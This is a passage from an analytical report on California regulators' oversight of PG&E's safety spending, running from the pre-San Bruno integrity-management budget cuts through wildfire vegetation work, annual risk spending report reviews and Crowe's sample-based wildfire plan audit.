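In 2008, PG&E's spending on integrity management was 35% below the first request, and in 2009 it was 39% below. The CPUC Consumer Protection and Safety Division reported these gaps as 30% and 32%, but those figures compare the request with the approved budget.

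A budget request is weak evidence of need, because managers who expect a cut have a reason to ask for more. Requests also change, so the size of a cut depends on which request is counted. For 2009, the gas transmission business lowered its request for integrity management from $25.6 million to $18.0 million before senior management approved $17.4 million, which was 32% below the first request and 3% below the second. For 2010, senior management announced a spending target first, and the gap between request and budget shrank to 11%. A request also does not show how much customers were paying for the work.

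The documents PG&E's employees wrote about the consequences are better evidence. In 2007, they estimated that the 2008 budget would have to be at least $18 million to meet the federal deadline and $22 million to meet that year's mileage targets. PG&E spent $15.2 million. The employees also warned that leaving out high-priority maintenance projects could endanger employees and the public, for example if a landslide broke a pipe. In October 2008, after learning that the next budget would be about as low, the manager of the expense program asked colleagues which inspections they could put off for a year or more and still catch up by the deadline.

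PG&E's approved integrity management budget for 2008 was 39% higher than its 2007 spending of $11.8 million. Most of the increase, $3.8 million, was for inspections that PG&E had previously recorded as capital. Without this accounting change, the budget would have risen by only $0.8 million, or about 7%. An auditor who compared only dollars could have mistaken the change for additional work.

PG&E also exceeded its approved maintenance budget in all three years. In 2009, it did so because of $6.9 million in unplanned work, including repairs to failed pipelines. The staff put that year's overspending at $6.3 million, three times the amount in the table. To help pay for the repairs, PG&E took $1.8 million from integrity management and cut another $1.8 million from planned maintenance, which delayed compressor overhauls and training for the operators of its gas storage sites. In October, it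 stopped corrosion maintenance for the rest of the year so that crews could fix leaks. In 2010, the overspending came from the explosion, which added about $24 million, according to the Division of Ratepayer Advocates.

Skipping planned maintenance can lead to more emergency repairs, so a utility's maintenance spending can rise because its system is getting worse.

### Miles of pipe replaced

In 1985, PG&E began a program to replace 2,467 miles of aging gas pipe, including about 500 miles of transmission pipe. In 2000, it moved the remaining transmission work into a new "risk management program", which had no yearly quota. According to the CPUC Consumer Protection and Safety Division, the old program would have required PG&E to replace 15 miles of transmission pipe a year, or 165 miles from 2000 through 2010, but PG&E replaced 25 miles in that period.

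The Commission gave a higher figure in D.12-12-030. It wrote that PG&E replaced about 4.4 miles a year under the new program through 2010, which comes to about 48 miles over 11 years. The staff quoted this rate in a footnote to the 25-mile figure but did not reconcile the two.

A difference in dates is unlikely to explain the gap, because at 4.4 miles a year PG&E would have replaced 25 miles in less than six years. The 25-mile count may also be too high, which would make the gap wider. Harpster corrected his report to say that PG&E knew it had installed the pipe, but not whether the pipe had replaced anything.

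The two figures may cover different work. The Commission found that about 160 of the 212.3 miles left on the old program's list were still unreplaced, which roughly fits its rate of 4.4 miles a year. It may have counted every mile that came off that list, including pipe PG&E replaced for other reasons, while Harpster counted only projects PG&E attributed to the risk program. This explanation is a guess based on the arithmetic. PG&E fell far short of 165 miles, replacing 15% of that distance by Harpster's figure and 29% by the Commission's.

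Harpster found little sign that PG&E was choosing the most dangerous pipe when it replaced fewer miles. Choosing that way could have made the smaller program safer, because replacing 25 miles of badly welded pipe might prevent more accidents than replacing 165 miles chosen by age. But PG&E did not prepare separate risk plans or track risk projects, and it stopped writing annual reports on the program in 2008. In internal papers, PG&E described the change as a way to save $60 million by 2009.

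### How PG&E inspected its pipes

For an in-line inspection, an operator sends a cylindrical device called a pig through a pipeline. Hundreds of sensors on the device detect dents, cracks and thinning walls. External corrosion direct assessment is cheaper. The operator works out where corrosion is most likely, digs down to the pipe in those places and examines it.

In 2007, a PG&E engineer compared two methods of inspecting one pipeline. In-line inspection would have cost more than $3 million and direct assessment about $360,000. He reported few physical obstacles to in-line inspection but recommended the cheaper method, and PG&E used it in 2009.

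According to a 2008 budget document, PG&E's gas engineers would "strongly prefer" in-line inspection for the pipelines under higher stress, but it was "not financially viable at current funding rates". The document described direct assessment as "much less thorough". PG&E defended direct assessment as legal, and one of its managers made the same point in an email that year, calling the method "certainly adequate" given the cost constraints.

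According to the CPUC Consumer Protection and Safety Division, in-line inspection accounted for 54% of the miles PG&E assessed from 2005 to 2008, but only 13% in 2009 and 2010. The average distance inspected in-line fell from 125 miles a year to 26. These figures imply that PG&E assessed about 230 miles a year by all methods in the first period and about 200 in the second. A count of total miles assessed would therefore show a decline of only about 14%, although in-line inspection fell by 79%.

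However, the 54% overstates how much PG&E had relied on in-line inspection. An inspection tool usually travels through long stretches of pipe outside the high consequence areas, and all of that distance counts toward the in-line total, while PG&E used direct assessment only inside those areas. The Division of Ratepayer Advocates calculated that in-line inspection's share within the high consequence areas fell from 20% to 7.5%.

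The pipelines themselves were an obstacle, as well as money in those three years. A review panel that the Commission created after the explosion found that only 17% of PG&E's transmission system could accommodate the pigs, compared with an average of 40% at other utilities that ran both transmission and distribution lines. Southern California Gas had used in-line tools to inspect 80% of its pipe in high consequence areas. PG&E had done little to adapt its older pipelines, so by 2008 direct assessment was the only quick option for many of them.

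Counts of work also depend on the quality of the underlying records. In 2007, PG&E's internal auditors found that an employee in one gas division had falsified records of completed work, and that supervisors had signed blank maintenance forms in advance. PG&E could not say how many miles of its transmission system it had surveyed for leaks, because each local office kept its own maps and logs.

A utility can also redefine what it has to inspect. In 2010, PG&E slowed its inspections because it planned to change its definition of "transmission line", which would have left it with fewer miles to inspect. It put the plan on hold too late to catch up, and assessed 191.5 miles against a goal of 215.

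### Did the budget cuts cause the explosion?

The CPUC's Consumer Protection and Safety Division argued that deferred maintenance and underfunding "made catastrophic failure inevitable". PG&E's lawyer argued that no reasonable operator could have prevented the accident once the company had buried the defective pipe in 1956.

The NTSB blamed both the 1956 defect and PG&E's later failure to find it, so its findings do not fully support either side. The pipe burst when pressure rose during poorly done electrical work at a PG&E terminal.

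PG&E's position is hard to reconcile with its own testimony. According to the Division of Ratepayer Advocates, PG&E admitted that an in-line inspection would have revealed the defects in Line 132, the pipeline that ruptured. PG&E had used direct assessment there instead, although its own written procedures stated a preference for in-line inspection. If PG&E had used in-line inspection on Line 132 and acted on the results, it would probably have prevented the explosion.

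It is less clear that a bigger budget would have led PG&E to use in-line inspection on Line 132. The budget papers link the cuts of 2008 to 2010 to cheaper inspections on other pipelines and across the program as a whole. In 2004, before those cuts, PG&E had planned in-line inspections for only 328 of the 975 miles it had to assess, so it might still have left Line 132 to direct assessment even if senior management had approved every dollar requested for 2008.

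The pipe replacement case has a similar gap. The Commission named Line 132 among the lines with pipe PG&E had not replaced, and the Division of Ratepayer Advocates said it was "possible" that PG&E would have replaced the line under the old program. But the staff's evidence that PG&E knew of questionable welds concerned pre-1950 parts of the line. The section that failed dated from 1956, so a crew sent to remove the oldest pipe could have left that section in place.

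PG&E's bad records would also have limited the benefit of more money. The company chose which pipes to inspect, and how, using a database that the Division of Ratepayer Advocates says was unreliable from the beginning. Extra inspections based on the same data could have been done on the wrong pipes or for the wrong defects.

The budget papers show that PG&E chose a method it knew was less thorough to save money, and postponed maintenance that its own staff had ranked as high priority. They are weaker evidence of what caused the accident, and cannot establish that the eight people who died would have lived if PG&E had spent what its engineers asked for. PG&E's conduct still matters to a regulator, because California law requires a utility to provide safe service whether or not an accident follows.

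PG&E's defective pipe was in the ground for 54 years before it failed, so a lack of accidents would not have shown that the company was spending enough.

### Wildfire work in the wrong places

Even an accurate count of work can mislead if the work was done in the wrong place. PG&E filed for bankruptcy in 2019 after several catastrophic wildfires in its territory. When the Commission approved the company's reorganization in 2020, it created a six-step enhanced oversight process that could end with PG&E losing its right to operate as an electric utility. Utility Dive quoted Commissioner Clifford Rechtschaffen as saying he knew of no other state commission with a process like it.

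On April 15, 2021, the CPUC (2021) announced that it had placed PG&E in the first step because of its "enhanced vegetation management", which is tree work around power lines in areas of high fire risk. PG&E had completed 1,878 miles of this work in 2020. Utilities now include mile counts in their annual spending reports, and by that measure PG&E's year would have looked productive.

But PG&E had also ranked its circuits by risk, and the CPUC's *Resolution M-4852* (2021) compared the rankings with the work done. Only 59 miles of the work, or 3.2% of the total, were on the 20 circuits that PG&E ranked as highest-risk in September 2020. Under its January 2021 ranking, the figure was 92 miles, or 4.9%. The low percentages can't be explained by PG&E having finished those circuits, because a significant part of their length still needed work. PG&E did enhanced tree work on 161 circuits that year,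 and the low-risk ones received the most attention.

The Commission's Wildfire Safety Division found the problem, which PG&E had not reported, through repeated requests to the company. During those requests, PG&E supplied three different risk rankings. In a statement quoted by Insurance Journal (2021), PG&E said it took the action seriously and had already improved its risk modeling and its oversight of where crews worked.

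The CPUC's *Resolution M-4864* (2022) describes three reasons PG&E later gave for the 2020 results. Crews had spent part of the year finishing work left over from 2019. PG&E had chosen locations with a model that weighted wildfire risk the same as four other factors, including electric reliability and capacity. And it had aimed to do 50% of the work on the riskiest 50% of its circuits.

The last reason is the most damaging because it means PG&E could have met its goal without using its risk rankings. If circuits are of similar length, a utility that picked them at random would still do about half its work on the riskiest half.

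For 2021, PG&E set a goal of doing 80% of the work in the riskiest 20% of its "circuit protection zones", which are segments of a circuit between two protective devices. It reported completing 1,983 miles, 98% of them in those zones. This was a real change in practice, but the 98% is not directly comparable with the earlier 5%, because the 5% covers 20 whole circuits and the 98% covers a fifth of all the zones, as ranked by a newer model.

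The Commission's staff also found that PG&E had not compared the modeled wildfire risk before and after the 2021 work. PG&E could show that its crews had gone to the places it considered most dangerous, but not how much the work had reduced the risk there. The CPUC (2022) nevertheless concluded in December 2022 that PG&E had completed the required corrective actions, and let it leave the enhanced oversight process.

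### Plans approved without proof of priority

Regulators had approved PG&E's wildfire plans during this period. The California State Auditor's *Electrical System Safety* (2022) criticized the Office of Energy Infrastructure Safety for approving plans that did not show utilities would do the most urgent work first. The office took over the Wildfire Safety Division's work in July 2021, and the auditor treated the two as one body. PG&E's 2020 plan received conditional approval in June 2020 even though PG&E had not described in enough detail where tree work was most necessary.

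The auditor relied partly on a monitor appointed by a federal court to oversee PG&E. The monitor found that PG&E did most of its enhanced tree work for 2019 in the less risky parts of its high fire-threat areas. As of August 2020, PG&E had also not done any of that year's planned enhanced inspections on about 1,000 transmission structures in those areas.

PG&E's "system hardening", which includes burying power lines or replacing bare wires with covered ones, had a similar problem. PG&E promised to harden 180 miles in 2021, and the monitor reported in November that the company had completed 168. But only 36.5 of those miles, or 22%, were in areas of high wildfire risk.

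The auditor set this result beside PG&E's promise to do 80% of the work in priority areas. The two figures are not directly comparable because the promise also covered areas PG&E was rebuilding after fires and areas where hardening would reduce the need for power shutoffs. The share of work that counted toward the promise may therefore have been much closer to 80% than the monitor's figure was. The promise itself was weak because PG&E could have kept it while doing little work where the fire risk was highest.

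The auditor traced the problem to the Office's review procedures. If a utility said little about how it used risk scores to choose which lines to harden, reviewers could let it fix that deficiency in a later plan. The auditor recommended that the Office make utilities resolve such problems before it approved their plans.

The Office strongly disagreed, saying that the auditor had confused approving a plan with checking whether a utility had carried it out, and that it could not reject a new plan because of failures under the old one. It had also made PG&E revise its 2021 plan to explain its new risk model. The Office argued that if it insisted on perfect models, it would have to reject plans for years, and utilities would have no approved commitments for it to enforce.

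The distinction is fair, and a compliance audit did catch the misplaced tree work of 2020. But the Wildfire Safety Division published that audit in February 2021, after the year's work was over. Compliance audits also work only when the plan makes a specific commitment. If a plan promises a number of miles without saying where, a utility can comply by working on the easiest miles.

The California State Auditor found that from 2016 through 2020 the Commission conducted field audits of fewer than 70% of the utilities' distribution districts, although its manual called for auditing all of them every five years. The districts it missed included parts of Butte, Tehama and Shasta counties, where major fires had occurred.

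California still examines the work and its cost in separate proceedings. In its resolution on PG&E's 2025 wildfire plan update, the CPUC did not consider costs, because state law leaves them to a general rate case or a separate application. Approval of the plan therefore does not show whether the work is worth its price or whether customers have already paid for it.

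## Annual spending reports and the staff who review them

California requires each large utility to file an annual Risk Spending Accountability Report. The report lists what the Commission authorized for safety, reliability and maintenance, what the utility spent, how much work it forecast and how much it did. Commission staff then review the report.

### From occasional audits to a yearly report

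PG&E has filed spending reports since 2011. The Commission ordered them in that year's rate case decision, where it also objected to PG&E replacing approved work with work that nobody had tested. In December 2014, the Commission reorganized rate cases around risk and added new reporting requirements (D.14-12-025). In February 2016, it assigned its Energy Division staff to review what utilities had spent on safety. The division wrote full reports on PG&E and Southern California Edison, then switched to shorter compliance letters, according to the CPUC's web page on the reports.

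The legislature added its own requirement in 2017 with Senate Bill 549. In an analysis of the bill quoted by the Public Advocates Office (2024), a Senate committee warned that unspent safety money may have contributed to the San Bruno explosion and to long outages after a windstorm in Southern California Edison's territory. The Commission set detailed rules in D.19-04-020 in 2019 and expanded them in D.22-10-002 in 2022.

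Coverage was uneven in the early years. The CPUC's web page lists staff responses to PG&E's reports for 2016, 2019, 2020 and 2021, but none for 2017 or 2018. Southern California Edison began filing annual reports only in 2018. San Diego Gas & Electric and SoCalGas initially filed interim reports that covered a limited set of risk projects. Comparisons between the utilities before about 2019 therefore rely on different kinds of report.

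### How a utility builds the report

A utility first divides the costs the Commission adopted in the rate case among its work categories. PG&E uses major work categories, which it splits into narrower "maintenance activity types". Where the Commission did not state an amount for an activity, PG&E imputes one, so the baseline has the same weakness as the estimates in the San Bruno audits. PG&E then enters its recorded cost, the authorized and completed units of work, and a status such as "proceeding as planned" or "canceled".

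The utility must explain a variance in either direction if it passes a threshold. PG&E's *Amendment to the 2023 Risk Spending Accountability Report* (2024) gives these thresholds, which staff were still using in December 2025:

| | Variance that requires an explanation |
|---|---|
| Expense | $10 million, or 20% if that is at least $5 million |
| Capital | $20 million, or 20% if that is at least $10 million |
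| Work units | 20% |

In 2024, for example, PG&E had an imputed $46.9 million for replacing worn overhead wires, or "conductor", outside high fire-threat areas, but spent $4.9 million. The shortfall of about $42 million is more than twice the capital threshold, so PG&E had to explain it.

Underspending on smaller programs can fall below the dollar thresholds. In 2023, the Commission authorized $7.1 million for PG&E to convert streetlights to LEDs, and PG&E did not complete 7,608 installations worth $6.8 million. This was nearly the whole program, but the amount was below the $10 million minimum for capital programs, so PG&E had to explain the shortfall only because of the number of units it had not installed. A utility could also underspend a $400 million expense program by $9 million without having to explain why.

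The unit threshold also works only where the utility has units to count. PG&E reports none for nuclear generation, power generation, customer service, information technology or human resources. It told staff that each dam, tunnel and canal is different, so it tracks the cost of each project instead. That is reasonable for a dam, but it leaves readers with only dollar figures to compare.

The 2022 rules close some of these gaps. If a utility spends less than 5% of a program's authorized amount, it must mark the program as canceled or deferred, or explain why it has not. It must also total its costs over the whole rate case period, state whether it expects to finish each program, and identify any cost it recorded in a different category from the forecast.

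Beginning with the reports for 2023, utilities have also had to include rate case spending unrelated to safety, such as employee benefits. This makes it easier to see where money might have gone, but the total in a "risk spending" report now includes more than safety spending.

### The first staff review

In October 2016, the Energy Division published its review of PG&E's safety-related spending in 2014 and 2015. The CPUC reported the totals below, in millions of dollars.

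| | Authorized | Spent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 4,165 | 3,815 | −351 (−8%) |
| 2015 | 3,893 | 4,173 | +281 (+7%) |
| Both years | 8,058 | 7,988 | −70 (−1%) |
| Both years, without separately recoverable costs | 8,058 | 7,816 | −242 (−3%) |

(Some rows do not add exactly because of rounding.)

PG&E attributed the swing between the two years to the late decision in its 2014 rate case and to the averaging formula that lowered authorized capital in 2015. It said it had spread its capital work evenly to avoid expanding and then shrinking its crews. The two-year total is consistent with that explanation.

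For the last row, staff removed $172 million that PG&E could recover through a two-way balancing account or an account for catastrophic events. They reasoned that, for shareholders, money PG&E could collect later was equivalent to money it had not spent. The adjustment is sound, but the remaining $242 million does not measure shareholders' gain because it combines expense and capital.

Spending on some individual programs also differed from the authorized amounts by a much larger percentage than total spending did. PG&E spent 52% less than authorized on replacing electric distribution transformers in 2014 and 26% less in 2015. On its program for managing the integrity of gas distribution pipes, it spent 19% less than authorized in 2014 and 38% less in 2015. But it exceeded its capital budget for major electric emergencies by $86.4 million, or 204%, in 2015, though it could recover some of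 that separately.

Staff found the largest gas shortfall in pipeline replacement. The Commission had authorized $566 million over the two years, and PG&E spent $424 million. PG&E explained that in 2014 it had begun replacing leaking service lines, the small pipes that run to individual buildings, instead of repairing them. It replaced fewer gas mains to pay for this. PG&E did spend about $90 million more capital than authorized in the category that includes service lines, which accounts for nearly two-thirds of the $143 million shortfall.

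PG&E's underspending on gas mapping is harder to excuse. The Commission had called mapping a safety priority and approved nearly all of PG&E's request, and the San Bruno explosion had shown the danger of poor records. PG&E spent only 43% of the authorized amount in 2014 and 44% in 2015, then based its 2017 forecast on that lower level of spending. Either the original request was too high or PG&E did less mapping than it had promised, but the dollar figures don't show which.

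### The dispute over PG&E's 2023 report

The Commission did not decide PG&E's 2023 rate case until November of that year. By then, PG&E had finished its planning and much of the physical work. As in 2014, the utility spent most of the money before it knew the authorized amounts.

PG&E filed its report on May 31, 2024, and corrected it on June 17. The original PDF had the wrong table in place of the one for electric distribution capital. PG&E also fixed a $0.4 million typing error and deleted a stray row. It called the errors minor, but its critics would rely on the omitted table more than any other.

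On August 21, the Public Advocates Office filed a challenge identifying five electric programs in which PG&E did less work than authorized in 2023, after also falling short in the previous rate case period.

| Program | Work not completed, 2020–2022 | Work not completed, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Overhead conductor replacement | 68% | 64% |
| Underground manhole inspections | 51% | 100% |
| Intrusive pole inspections | 15% | 55% |
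| Repairs to critical underground equipment | 40% | 41% |
| General underground repairs | 20% | 20% |

(The footnotes in the challenge cite the opposite years' reports for the two pole figures, so those may be transposed.)

PG&E spent more than authorized on the pole inspections in both periods, although it inspected fewer poles than planned. It also overspent on both kinds of underground repair from 2020 to 2022 while completing less of the work than planned.

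PG&E wrote in its 2022 report that it had "decided not to inspect manholes in 2022" and would continue the inspection program in the next rate case period. It inspected none in 2023 either, because it prioritized other work in the same category.

The advocates focused most on the conductor replacement program. PG&E fell 47 miles short on replacing conductor in 2023, and it reports about 3,000 incidents of fallen lines a year. The advocates also cited an independent monitor's finding that overhead conductors caused 101 of the 183 fires started by failed equipment in high fire-risk areas from 2017 to 2022. That finding is weak evidence for this program, because the program replaces conductor outside high fire-threat areas. The fallen-line count is better evidence of the hazard, though it covers the whole system, including high fire-threat areas.

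The Public Advocates Office calculated that, across electric distribution, PG&E had diverted about $155 million from 16 capital programs, although its list contains only 15. The programs include substation breakers, underground cable and underground switches. The office also published charts of the largest "funds not accounted for", a misleading label for the authorized amount minus spending. The charts are not evidence that money is missing from PG&E's books.

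On the gas side, the advocates pointed to old pipe at risk from landslides and other ground movement. PG&E had replaced or otherwise dealt with about 99 miles of this pipe by the end of 2023, against a target of 123 miles. But it replaced only 0.15 miles in 2022 and 0.05 miles in 2023, compared with 20.6 miles in 2018. The 0.05 miles came from other programs, and PG&E completed no work in the program the Commission had funded for this purpose.

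### PG&E's answers

The June amendment came before the challenge, so PG&E's defense is instead in its answers to data requests from the Public Advocates Office, which attached those answers to its filing.

PG&E said it had based its forecast on the best information available in early 2021. Since then, more customers had asked for new connections than it expected, emergency replacements had risen, and repairing a backlog of defects had become part of its wildfire plan. The law requires PG&E to connect customers, so it could not put that work off. It slowed lower-priority programs instead and said it expected to keep doing so through 2026.

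These are plausible reasons to change a plan, but they do not fully explain why the Commission was still authorizing $43 million for conductor replacement in November 2023. PG&E had completed only about a third of the work in the previous period, and by November it must have known that it would fall well short again.

The advocates asked where the money had gone. PG&E named some programs that received it, but said it does not match each cut to a particular increase. According to PG&E, when weather, supply or staffing slows some programs, their money goes to others that are ready to start. This is a normal way to manage a large budget, but it means nobody outside the company can check whether the work that replaced the conductor program was more urgent.

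The two sides disagreed most sharply over plans to catch up on authorized work. The advocates asked PG&E for steps and completion dates for 40 programs. PG&E refused, noting that in 2022 the Commission had declined to make utilities file "action plans" with their spending reports. The advocates replied that they have a legal right to request information relevant to their work, regardless of what the reports must contain. After the two sides met in August, PG&E said its program managers "did not identify any specific action plans" to complete the authorized work by 2026, but that some programs might still make up part of the shortfall.

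PG&E was right that the 2022 decision did not require action plans. The Commission had considered them unnecessary because utilities would already have to track cumulative spending and report whether they expected to finish each program. PG&E's report weakens that reasoning. It marked general underground repairs as "proceeding as planned" although 20% of the year's work was not done. When the advocates asked why, PG&E answered about spending rather than work, saying it could not predict whether it would end up spending more or less than the authorized amount.

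The Public Advocates Office urged the Commission to reconsider. It proposed that each utility file a plan to finish overdue work or justify dropping it, and that the Commission's safety staff approve the plan and check progress every year. It also argued that shareholders should pay any extra cost of catching up, because customers had already funded the work.

### The review of PG&E's 2024 spending

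PG&E filed its next report in July 2025, and staff responded on December 8. According to the CPUC's *2024 Pacific Gas and Electric Company Risk Spending Accountability Report Review* (2025), PG&E spent $15.8 billion in 2024, which was $2.1 billion, or 15.4%, above the adopted amount. Expense spending was $555 million over, and capital spending was $1.54 billion over.

Much of the overspending was not on safety work. Companywide costs, such as employee health care, retirement and incentive pay, exceeded the adopted amount by $463 million, which is 83% of the net overspending on expense. The largest capital item was connecting new customers. The table shows the five electric distribution categories with the largest capital overspending, in millions of dollars.

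| Category | Adopted | Spent | Above adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| New customer connections | 683 | 1,184 | 501 |
| Routine emergency replacement | 261 | 480 | 220 |
| Pole replacement | 379 | 572 | 193 |
| Major emergencies | 69 | 192 | 123 |
| General overhead replacement | 243 | 358 | 115 |

Some spending above the adopted amount was authorized. In July 2024, the Commission approved more money for customer connections and related capacity work (D.24-07-008), and PG&E recorded $582 million for this work in an interim memorandum account that year. PG&E can also recover some emergency and maintenance costs through balancing accounts.

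Staff examined ten programs where PG&E's explanations seemed inadequate. Their findings show how many different things can produce a variance.

PG&E spent 74% more than the adopted amount on a program that replaces worn overhead equipment. Each replacement cost $14,149, but the Commission had based rates on a cost of $7,415. Dividing the totals by these unit costs gives about 17,800 replacements, compared with 19,500 authorized, so PG&E spent $107 million extra to do about 9% less work. In a related repair program, it spent more than six times the adopted amount. The same calculation gives about 58,000 repairs, compared with 24,000 authorized, so the extra money paid for more work, although each repair also cost far more than expected.

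PG&E's forecasts of unit costs were closer to the actual costs in both programs, but the Commission adopted lower figures based on 2016–2018 data. Other parties had recommended those lower figures for the repair program. Part of this "overspending" therefore reflects a baseline that was too low.

Accounting changes produced other variances. PG&E appeared to underspend by $155 million on emergency preparedness after moving many of those costs to a wildfire category that did not exist when it filed the rate case. The new category had no adopted amount and $97 million of spending. PG&E had also forecast five jobs in a program to treat corrosion on exposed gas pipe and completed 23. Twelve of the 23 counted only because PG&E had lowered the minimum length of recoating that qualifies as capital from 100 feet to 40.

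PG&E also spent $22 million on a program to protect gas transmission equipment from excess pressure. The Commission had refused to fund the program in the 2023 rate case because it found that the benefits did not justify the cost. PG&E went ahead because it ranked overpressure among its highest safety risks. In this case, PG&E used its freedom to move money between programs to do more safety work, but it also overrode the Commission's judgment about what was worth funding. Staff asked how much PG&E had taken from other programs to cover the cost, and PG&E did not tell them.

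### Conductor replacement again

The conductor program fell further behind in 2024, when PG&E spent 89% less than the adopted amount. PG&E first told staff it had prioritized strengthening lines against wildfire. It later said the main reason was emergency replacements, extra capacity and new poles. It gave no dollar amounts for any of these transfers, and staff concluded that without those amounts it was "impossible to verify" that the underspending was prudent.

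Staff also asked when PG&E expected to finish the work. PG&E again cited the Commission's rejection of action plans, and staff replied that the utility had mischaracterized a simple request for an estimated date.

The Public Advocates Office, in comments that the CPUC summarized, said PG&E underspent on the program by $101 million from 2020 through 2024. The office linked this to the $220 million that PG&E overspent on routine emergency replacements in 2024 alone, arguing that the company pays more for failures because it neglects planned work. This is plausible, and an independent monitor had found that PG&E was replacing only about half the miles its own standards called for. But the emergency category covers other equipment as well as conductor, so skipped conductor work may explain only a small part of the $220 million.

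### The gas spending that staff did not examine

The total overspending also obscured large underspending on gas expense. PG&E spent $859 million in this category in 2024, $275 million (24%) below the adopted amount, according to the tables attached to the CPUC's review. The figures below are in millions of dollars.

| Gas expense category | Adopted | Spent | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution leak surveys | 38.4 | 26.9 | −30% |
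| Distribution preventive maintenance | 51.3 | 31.9 | −38% |
| Distribution integrity management | 30.4 | 11.9 | −61% |
| Transmission pipeline maintenance | 39.9 | 24.5 | −39% |
| Transmission reliability and general maintenance | 102.3 | 64.6 | −37% |

These shortfalls do not prove that PG&E skipped work. It may have found cheaper ways to survey for leaks, or recorded some costs elsewhere, as it did with emergency preparedness. About $50 million of the total shortfall was in a category for balancing accounts, where unspent money normally goes back to customers. But PG&E also cut its budgets for inspections and routine maintenance before San Bruno. Staff examined ten programs in detail, none of which was a gas expense program.

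### What the reviewers check

The CPUC's six formal recommendations for PG&E all concern its spending report. Staff asked PG&E to make its tables accurate, say which kinds of work have no units, and treat subcategories consistently. They also asked it to describe the work done in every program without authorized units, give a completion status for every safety program, and combine its spreadsheets.

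PG&E had applied the 5% rule to the whole four-year period, which let it avoid labeling a program as canceled or deferred after a year of almost no spending. It had also reported completion status only for programs that were underspent by more than the threshold. Under that method, PG&E would not have had to say when it would finish its 2023 pole inspections, which were over budget and more than half undone.

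The reviewers compared PG&E's report with the rules, picked out weak explanations and sent the company questions. Their evidence for what PG&E spent and how much work it did consists of the company's tables and answers. They cite no invoices, contracts or visits to work sites. The annual review does not replace Crowe's testing of individual transactions under the wildfire plans.

The review has limits even as a check on the numbers. Its summary table, based on PG&E's original filing, lists gas expense as $821 million, while the attached table uses corrected data and lists $859 million. Staff also wrote that two severe weather events had added "about $80,000 and $32,000" to an overrun of $168 million. They almost certainly meant $80 million and $32 million, since the amounts as written are too small to explain the overrun.

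Staff did not finish the review until December 2025, when PG&E had nearly completed another year of work. The review does not require any penalty, refund or catch-up work.

### Does anyone audit the spending?

Ava Community Energy is a public agency that buys electricity for customers in part of PG&E's territory. In a January 2026 paper for Ava, *Evaluating the Drivers of PG&E Electricity Rate Growth*, Huang and Quiroz (2026) wrote that the Commission "does not regularly audit" whether utilities spent rate case money as authorized, although state law calls for such audits. They warned that customers could pay for the same work more than once, or for work that never happens. They recommended that the Commission hire more auditors and review past spending whenever a utility asks for new rates.

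Ava competes with PG&E to supply power, and its customers pay PG&E to deliver it, so Ava is not a neutral observer. The paper is mainly about why rates rose, and it supports the claim about auditing by citing the statute rather than surveying the audits the Commission has done.

The other evidence in the paper is indirect. Huang and Quiroz cite a 2023 State Auditor report that found the Public Advocates Office reviewed only 10% of PG&E's balancing accounts in 2021–22, containing 4% of the costs across all the accounts. This scrutiny was thin, but the office represents customers and is not the Commission's auditor. Ava's analysts also found that nobody contested 29% of the distribution costs in PG&E's 2023 rate case, up from 23% in the 2020 case. If nobody questions a cost before the Commission approves it, a later check on how the utility used the money matters more.

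They ran into the problem themselves when they compared the two rate cases. They suspected that PG&E had moved some routine maintenance into its wildfire categories but could not confirm it from public records.

The Commission has an audit division, which weakens the broadest version of Ava's charge. In a July 2024 letter, the CPUC (2024) sent PG&E a final audit report and gave it 45 days to submit a correction plan with specific steps and target dates. That is a firmer demand than anything in the Energy Division's review. But a single audit does not show that the Commission regularly compares rate case money with the work it was meant to fund, and the Commission has no known public reply to the charge.

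Ava is probably right on the narrower point. Staff review the reports every year but take the utility's recorded costs and unit counts largely on trust. The Commission also asked in 2026 what auditing of wildfire money it should do, so it probably had no routine for it already.

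## Sample-based audits of the first wildfire plans

The staff who review annual spending reports cite no invoices or timesheets, but Crowe had examined some for an earlier audit. In June 2020, the Commission's Wildfire Safety Division hired Crowe to audit six investor-owned utilities' spending under their first wildfire mitigation plans, which covered 2019 and 2020. The division's successor, the Office of Energy Infrastructure Safety, published the reports on the three largest utilities between October and December 2021. Crowe made eight findings about PG&E and two each about Southern California Edison and San Diego Gas & Electric.

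### From underspending to double payment

The San Bruno dispute was mainly about whether PG&E had left money unspent. By 2019, PG&E was spending more than the Commission had authorized. The table shows figures for PG&E's electric distribution business, in millions of dollars, from the appendices to Crowe's audit.

| | Expense, imputed | Expense, recorded | Variance | Capital, imputed | Capital, recorded | Variance |
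|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 595 | 510 | −85 | 1,662 | 1,508 | −154 |
| 2018 | 630 | 573 | −58 | 1,533 | 1,789 | +257 |
| 2019 | 659 | 821 | +162 | 1,493 | 1,933 | +439 |
| 2020 | 967 | 2,038 | +1,072 | 2,218 | 2,475 | +257 |

(Some rows do not add exactly because of rounding. Recorded expense for 2020 includes $619 million in balancing and memorandum accounts that had no imputed amount.)

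From 2017 through 2019, PG&E's total expense was within about 1% of the imputed amount. But it spent $187.6 million more than the imputed amount on vegetation management, 21% less on patrols and inspections, and 17% less on preventive maintenance of overhead lines. PG&E recorded another $188.3 million of distribution inspection costs in its wildfire accounts and had to write them off under a 2020 settlement, so the shortfall on inspections doesn't mean that it inspected less.

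PG&E could ask customers to pay for costs in its wildfire memorandum accounts but not for ordinary overruns. It so stood to gain from classifying a cost as wildfire work, even if the 2017 rate case already covered it. Crowe's main task was to find out whether the costs in those accounts were incremental.

### How Crowe chose what to test

Crowe followed the federal government's auditing standards, which require enough evidence to give a reasonable basis for each conclusion. Its three objectives concerned rate case funding, duplication and compliance with the wildfire plans.

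PG&E records the cost of each job in an "order", which includes labor, materials and a share of overheads. Crowe obtained a database of these orders from January 2017 onward and reconciled its totals with PG&E's quarterly financial reports, rate case applications, wildfire plans and earlier cost claims, which could reveal missing or altered entries. But PG&E had produced all of those documents, so their agreement shows that the company reported its costs consistently and is only weak evidence that its crews did the work.

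Crowe then drew a random sample of 40 expense items and 40 capital items. These contained about 25,000 transactions, too many to test, so Crowe narrowed the selection to 60 expense orders and 60 capital orders, choosing some deliberately to cover different categories of work. Where an order still contained many transactions, Crowe picked from them at random, for a final sample of 143 transactions. The 120 orders represented $18 million of expense and $101 million of capital spending. By comparison, PG&E estimated that it spent $1.09 billion on its main wildfire programs in 2019 alone.

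For these transactions, Crowe asked for invoices, timesheets, business cases and other records. It checked whether the documents supported the cost, whether PG&E had charged it to the right account and period, whether the wildfire plan and memorandum account allowed it, and whether the service took place where PG&E said it did.

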